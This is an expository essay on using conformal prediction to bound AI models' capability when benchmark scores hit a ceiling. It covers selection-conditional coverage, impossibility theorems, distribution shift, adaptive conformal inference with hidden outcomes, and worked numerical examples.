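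There is some theory behind counting what remains. Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, study classification, where a prediction set is a list of possible labels and its size is the number of labels. They penalise a set C by

|C| + (1/λ) × (1 if C misses the true label, otherwise 0),

where |C| is the number of labels and λ, between 0 and 1, controls the cost of a miss. The best possible set contains every label with a probability of at least λ. The information in new evidence is the amount by which it lowers the expected penalty of the best set. Averaging this quantity over all values of λ gives Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Zhang and Bates prove that the average reduction in the size of conformal sets lies between two members of this family, apart from error terms for an imperfect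 predictor and a finite calibration set.

Their theorems do not cover intervals on a continuous scale, but sorting capability into bands turns the problem into classification. The number of bands not ruled out is the same whether scores are expressed as percentages or logits. However, this count gives every band equal weight, although ruling out the most dangerous one may matter far more than ruling out the safest. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) addresses this by letting the analyst define which sets count as informative and weight each by its usefulness.

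Reporting only the informative intervals can raise the share that are wrong. If an evaluator computes 90% intervals for 100 models, about ten will be wrong. If only 20 of the intervals settle a decision and the evaluator publishes only those, all ten errors could be among them, and half of the published intervals would be wrong. The method in that paper therefore also limits the share of wrong sets among those the analyst selects.

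The evaluator must also fix the thresholds before seeing the result, because almost any interval excludes something, and it is easy to find a threshold afterward that makes the interval look useful. If two bands remain, the interval doesn't show which is more likely, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) stresses that this is true of the members of any conformal set. A developer left with "safeguards" and "withholding" can rule out normal release, but needs other evidence or a rule about caution to choose between the remaining two.

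### The lack of direct tests

No published study appears to have applied conformal methods for interval-valued outcomes to a saturated AI benchmark. The argument for preferring a ceiling that few models reach is therefore based on general theory and invented examples.

Several studies use ordinary conformal prediction in AI evaluation, but they predict recorded results or ratings. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predict missing benchmark scores. *SCALES* (2026) gives 90% intervals for evaluation results, and randomly altering 20% to 60% of the input features widened these intervals. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) computes intervals for models' Elo ratings, which come from pairwise comparisons. Its preferred rating method shortened the intervals by an average of 56% on each of two datasets.

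*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) comes closer to the problem of a bounded scale. It builds intervals for human ratings from an AI judge's ratings. After an adjustment at the boundaries, the intervals contained the human rating in 97.8% of the cases where the judge was wrong. But they were about 3.6 points wide on average, and the judge could be off by at most four points, so most of them ruled out very little, which isn't clear from the coverage figure alone.

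Researchers could test the effect of the ceiling's position with existing data. They would take a benchmark that still separates the best models and replace every score above an artificial ceiling with "at or above the ceiling". They could then compute intervals from the altered scores and check them against the originals, with the ceiling at the 80th, 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found 23 benchmarks with at least 30 scores each. With 30 calibration models, a one-sided 90% limit is finite only if at most two are at the ceiling. The expected number is six with the ceiling at the 80th percentile and three at the 90th, so researchers would usually need a lower coverage target to get a finite limit in those two cases. With the ceiling at the 99th percentile, the limit would nearly always be finite, but most sets of 30 models would have none at the ceiling, so researchers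 would need more models to test how well the intervals work for those that reach it.

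## Whether coverage extends to the strongest new models

A developer whose new model has just reached the benchmark's ceiling wants an upper limit on that model's capability. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over all new models, and only if they are exchangeable with the calibration models. Average coverage can meet the target even if the intervals miss the true capability of every model at the ceiling. Exchangeability is also doubtful for a model that its developer built to beat every earlier one.

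### Eight of 99 models at the ceiling

Suppose an evaluator has 99 calibration models and no information that distinguishes them in advance. The benchmark's ceiling is an ability of 150, and eight of the models have reached it. The counting rule allows up to nine models at the ceiling, so a one-sided 90% upper limit is finite. It equals the 90th smallest ability, which is the second highest among the 91 models below the ceiling and is 147 in this example.

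If a new model is exchangeable with the other 99, its ability is at most 147 with probability 90%. If 8% of new models reach the ceiling, the coverage breaks down as follows:

| New models | Share | Coverage of the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Below the ceiling | 92% | 97.8% |
| At the ceiling | 8% | 0% |
| All | 100% | 90% |

The limit meets its 90% guarantee overall but is wrong for every saturated model, since each has an ability of at least 150. Once a new model reaches the ceiling, the evaluator knows the limit is wrong for that model, so the 90% no longer applies to it. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a medical version of the problem, in which a doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of all patients and still be wrong for every patient under 25.

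Raising marginal coverage does not produce a useful upper limit. The saturated models make up 8% of the population, so an overall error rate of 0.8% would guarantee them 90% coverage even if every error fell on them. But with 8% of models at the ceiling, a 99.2% upper limit is infinite in almost every sample.

### Calibrating on saturated models only

A more direct approach is to calibrate the saturated models separately. Vovk (2012) proves in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that sorting cases into categories by a fixed rule and calibrating within each category gives the stated coverage in each one.

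In the example, this leaves eight calibration models, all with infinite errors. The other 91 models cannot replace them, because abilities below 150 don't show how far above 150 the saturated models' abilities are.

The evaluator therefore needs to measure the eight models on a harder test. Suppose their measured abilities are 151, 153, 154, 158, 160, 163, 169 and 178. For 80% coverage, k is ⌈9 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the upper limit for the next saturated model is 178. For 90% coverage, k is 9 but there are only eight models, so the limit is still infinite. Measuring one more saturated model would make it finite.

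Evaluators often single out a model in a more complicated way, for instance because it came first among several new releases. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, provide intervals that remain valid after this kind of choice. They aim for selection-conditional coverage:

P( Y ∈ C(X) | the new case was selected ) ≥ 1 − α.

Their method finds the calibration cases that are comparable with the selected one:

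1. Swap the selected new case with one of the calibration cases, and apply the selection rule again.
2. Keep the calibration case if the rule now selects it.
3. Repeat this for every calibration case. The ones kept form the reference set.
4. Compute the conformal interval from the errors in the reference set alone.

For example, suppose five new models take a preliminary test, the runner-up scores 80, and the evaluator reports an interval only for the best model. The reference set is then the calibration models that scored above 80, because any of them would have been selected in the best model's place. If the evaluator instead selects every model that reaches the ceiling, the reference set is the eight saturated models.

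The guarantee requires that the cases be exchangeable before selection and that the selection rule not depend on the order of the calibration cases. The evaluator must also know the outcomes in the reference set, but the benchmark's ceiling prevents the evaluator from observing them.

Ignoring selection can make the error rate much higher than intended. Jin and Ren cite an example from a drug-discovery dataset, in which the analyst set the marginal error rate at 1% and then looked only at the compounds that the method had labelled as active. More than 30% of those labels were wrong.

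### What no method can guarantee

A stronger guarantee would apply to each model given its own inputs, such as its training compute and its scores on other tests:

P( Y ∈ C(X) | X = x ) ≥ 1 − α, for every distribution and almost every x.

Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee 1 − α coverage at every input value for every data distribution, building on a lemma from Lei and Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012). When the outcome is a number, any method with this guarantee must return a set of infinite length with probability at least 1 − α at almost every input value that has probability zero. An exact amount of training compute, measured on a continuous scale, is such a value. A finite dataset will almost certainly contain no other case with that value, so the data cannot rule out completely different outcomes there.

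Barber and colleagues studied a weaker guarantee, which requires coverage of 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, without naming the groups in advance. They found that no method can do substantially better than raising marginal coverage to 1 − αδ. To get 95% coverage in every group that contains at least a tenth of the population, an analyst would need intervals about as wide as those with 99.5% marginal coverage.

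These theorems do not rule out a guarantee at the ceiling. Vovk's result does not apply to input values with positive probability, and a score exactly at the ceiling is one of these, since 8 of the 99 models share it. An evaluator who calibrates only on models with that score can get valid and even narrow intervals, given enough such models. If the inputs also include training compute, each model's combination of inputs becomes unique, but the evaluator can still define "at the ceiling" as a group beforehand. The obstacle to an upper limit for saturated models is therefore the lack of outcomes above the ceiling, not the impossibility theorems.

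An evaluator may want coverage for several overlapping groups, such as saturated models, open-weight models and models from one developer. Barber and colleagues compute an error limit for each group and use the largest limit among the groups that contain the new case. This works if the collection of groups is simple relative to the number of calibration cases. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists other partial solutions, including separate coverage for each outcome label and a requirement that coverage be correct on average under chosen weightings of the inputs.

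### How much coverage a trend can cost

Even perfect data on past saturated models would not guarantee coverage for new ones if ability rises over time. Suppose the eight models at the ceiling are also the eight most recent of the 99. If the models were exchangeable, the chance of this would be about one in 170 billion. If every new flagship model is stronger than all its predecessors, an upper limit equal to the 90th smallest past ability would always be too low.

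The coverage guarantee of split conformal prediction can still hold when ability rises over time, because it requires only that the prediction errors be exchangeable. A predictor that uses release dates or training compute may forecast this rise correctly. Coverage then depends on whether its errors for new models resemble its errors for old ones.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, measure what happens when they do not. Their version of the method gives each past case a weight, which the analyst fixes in advance and usually makes smaller for older cases. It satisfies

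P( Y ∈ C(X) ) ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · d( R(Z), R(Zⁱ) ).

Z is the sequence of cases, including the new one, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with the new case and the i-th case swapped. R turns a sequence into its list of errors, and d is the total variation distance between the distributions of the errors before and after the swap. The weights w̃ᵢ, together with the new case's own weight, add up to 1. The loss of coverage is at most a weighted average of how much each swap changes the distribution of the errors. If the cases are exchangeable, the swaps leave that distribution unchanged and there is no loss.

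Suppose the cases are independent and their distribution shifts by at most ε, in total variation distance, from one release to the next. The analyst gives the latest case a weight of ρ, the one before it ρ², and so on, with the new case at 1. The loss is then at most

2ε / (1 − ρ).

A smaller ρ lowers this bound by giving more weight to recent cases, but it also leaves fewer cases with much weight. A 90% interval can be finite only if 1 − ρ is below 0.1. Otherwise the new case's own weight exceeds 10% of the total, and the method treats its unknown error as infinite. The bound on the coverage loss is therefore above 20ε for any finite 90% interval. If ε is 0.01, the coverage this formula guarantees is below 70%.

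Actual losses are often smaller. Barber and colleagues tested three methods with a 90% target on simulated sequences of 2,000 cases and on Australian electricity data:

| Data | Ordinary conformal | Older errors count less | Predictor also favours recent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90.0% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Two sudden changes | 83.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Gradual drift | 83.8% | 88.8% | 90.7% |
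| Electricity | 85.2% | 89.0% | 89.3% |

The ordinary method's coverage drops steeply right after each sudden change, which these averages don't show. Differences between places can reduce coverage as much as differences over time. In an experiment on the 2020 US election, ordinary intervals calibrated on counties in the Eastern time zone covered only 74.3% of counties elsewhere.

Weighting recent cases more heavily can also make the upper limit infinite when scores reach a ceiling, because the saturated models tend to be the recent ones. With equal weights, the eight saturated models and the new case hold 9% of the total weight, just under the 10% at which the upper limit becomes infinite. If the eight are the latest releases, this combined share rises to 14% with ρ = 0.99 and to 37% with ρ = 0.95, so the upper limit is infinite in both cases. The evaluator gets the finite limit of 147 only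 by treating old, weak models as equally good evidence about the next release.

### Adaptive conformal inference and hidden outcomes

Instead of fixing weights in advance, an evaluator can adjust the intervals after seeing how the previous ones did. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this with a simple rule. Let αₜ be the miss rate that the method uses to build interval number t. Let errₜ be 1 if that interval missed the outcome and 0 if it covered it. Then

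αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where γ is a step size. With a target miss rate α of 0.1 and the step size of 0.005 that they used, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss thus cancels nine hits, and αₜ is stable only when about a tenth of the intervals miss. If αₜ falls below zero, the next interval is infinite and cannot miss.

Gibbs and Candès prove that, after T predictions, the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

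( max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ ) / (Tγ),

whatever process generates the data. When they predicted stock-market volatility, coverage stayed near 90% even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, when a non-adaptive method failed.

The market produced a new outcome every trading day, but a set of AI models may contain only a hundred cases. With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound after 100 models is 1.81, which is too large to restrict a miss rate. A step size of 0.1 reduces the bound to 0.1, but a single miss then cuts αₜ from 10% to 1%, so the intervals swing between narrow and extremely wide. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average miss rate, so the misses may still fall on the most capable releases.

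At a ceiling, the evaluator often cannot compute errₜ at all. Suppose the upper limit for a new model is 160 and the model reaches the ceiling of 150. Its ability could be 155, which the limit covers, or 190, which it doesn't. The evaluator could respond in several ways:

- Skip the update. αₜ then stays where it is, however badly the limits fit the saturated models. If every new model is saturated and every limit is finite and above the ceiling, the method has stalled completely.
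- Count the unknown outcome as a hit. The limits gradually shrink until some fall below 150 and produce visible misses. In the long run a tenth of the intervals will miss visibly, but abilities above the finite limits add misses that nobody records.
- Count the unknown outcome as a miss. The true miss rate then stays at or below 10% in the long run. But every finite limit for a saturated model counts as a miss, so if all new models are saturated, about nine in ten of them get an infinite limit.

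The cautious option gives honest coverage, but it brings back the open-ended interval of the lower-bound view.

Other researchers have relaxed the need for complete feedback. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that existing methods for this setting typically assume that the analyst sees the true outcome at every step. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) go furthest in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*. Their method receives no feedback on whether the intervals it issues are right. At random steps, it obtains the true outcome instead of making a prediction, and it uses these outcomes to calculate how every candidate setting would have performed.

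Over T steps, the method needs a share of about T^(−1/3) of the outcomes, which is about 100 outcomes when T is 1,000. The possible shortfall in coverage shrinks at the same rate. For saturated models, getting these outcomes would mean giving a harder test to a random sample of the models. With only 27 models, about nine would take the harder test, and the guaranteed coverage could be far below the target.

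### Hourly forecasts for 50 agents

Adaptive intervals have worked on one kind of AI evaluation. In *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) collected hourly data on 50 agents and gave each agent a single score, weighted 35% on benchmark results, 25% on adoption, 20% on the tone of online comments, and 20% on the state of the surrounding software project. They forecast each agent's score up to 72 hours ahead, using the first 70% of the history to fit the method and the rest to calibrate it.

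At the 24-hour horizon, actual coverage was within 0.02 of the stated level at every level tested. The 80% intervals covered 81% of scores and were 0.098 wide on average. After a new release of Windsurf, a coding agent, the adaptive intervals widened by 35% within six hours and then narrowed again over 48 hours. Ordinary conformal intervals kept the same width and lost coverage.

The study also shows that coverage can be good on average but poor for one group of agents. For the 15 agents on which online sources disagreed most, 80% intervals covered only 64.6% of scores. Calibrating these agents separately raised their coverage to 80.4% and widened their intervals by 22%. The exact figures need some caution because they are inconsistent. If the other 35 agents had 80% coverage, as Gao and colleagues report, average coverage for all 50 would have been about 75%, not the 80.4% they give. They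 also give the number of volatile agents with coverage below 75% as five in one place and 11 in another.

The scores did not come near a ceiling. The highest that Gao and colleagues list is 0.606, for Claude Code, and its 72-hour interval has an upper bound of 0.64. The intervals predict the recorded score, which the researchers see once the forecast time arrives, so the adaptive rule always receives feedback. The results are good evidence that frequent recalibration works for repeated measurements of the same agents, but much weaker evidence about a model with no history or about ability that the score cannot measure.

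### Slow drift and sudden jumps

Defenders of conformal methods can reply that exchangeability need not be exact. If capability rises gradually and evaluators recalibrate after each release, the newest calibration models will closely resemble the next model, and little coverage will be lost. The drift simulations support this. Newer methods also need weaker assumptions. An earlier bound on how closely adaptive conformal inference tracks the right miss rate required the size of the shift to be known. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a method that adapts to shifts whose size is unknown and changes over time.

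The reply is convincing for a series of small updates to one model. It is much less convincing for a new generation trained with a different method, such as the first reasoning models, whose mathematical ability the transcript judge badly underestimated. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) reports that most existing methods adapt slowly, and proposes revising past predictions to speed up adaptation.

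For a sudden change followed by k stable cases, Barber and colleagues show that coverage falls by at most ρᵏ. For the first model of a new generation, k is zero and the bound is 1, so the formula guarantees no coverage. With ρ = 0.95, the bound falls below five percentage points only after 59 models of the new generation. Barber and colleagues add that when a new case is entirely unlike the past data, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

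An invented example illustrates the possible loss of coverage. Suppose a predictor's errors for the old generation are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. Errors for the new generation have the same spread, but scores exceed predictions by 10 points on average. The evaluator sets a 90% upper limit using a large calibration set with equal weights.

| Share of calibration models from the new generation | Coverage for the next new-generation model |
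|---|---|
| 0% | 24% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 30% | 68% |
| 50% | 80% |

Recalibration works in this example, but coverage is still ten percentage points too low when half of the calibration set comes from the new generation. Coverage would recover sooner if the evaluator discarded the old generation entirely, since a finite 90% limit needs only nine new models. But the evaluator would have to recognise the jump, and would have no finite limit until those nine were available.

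The figures in the table also assume that the evaluator can measure the new models' capability. If all of these models score at the ceiling, adding them to the calibration set soon makes the interval's upper limit infinite. Frequent recalibration can therefore produce finite intervals that cover the strongest models only if evaluators keep producing tests that those models partly fail.
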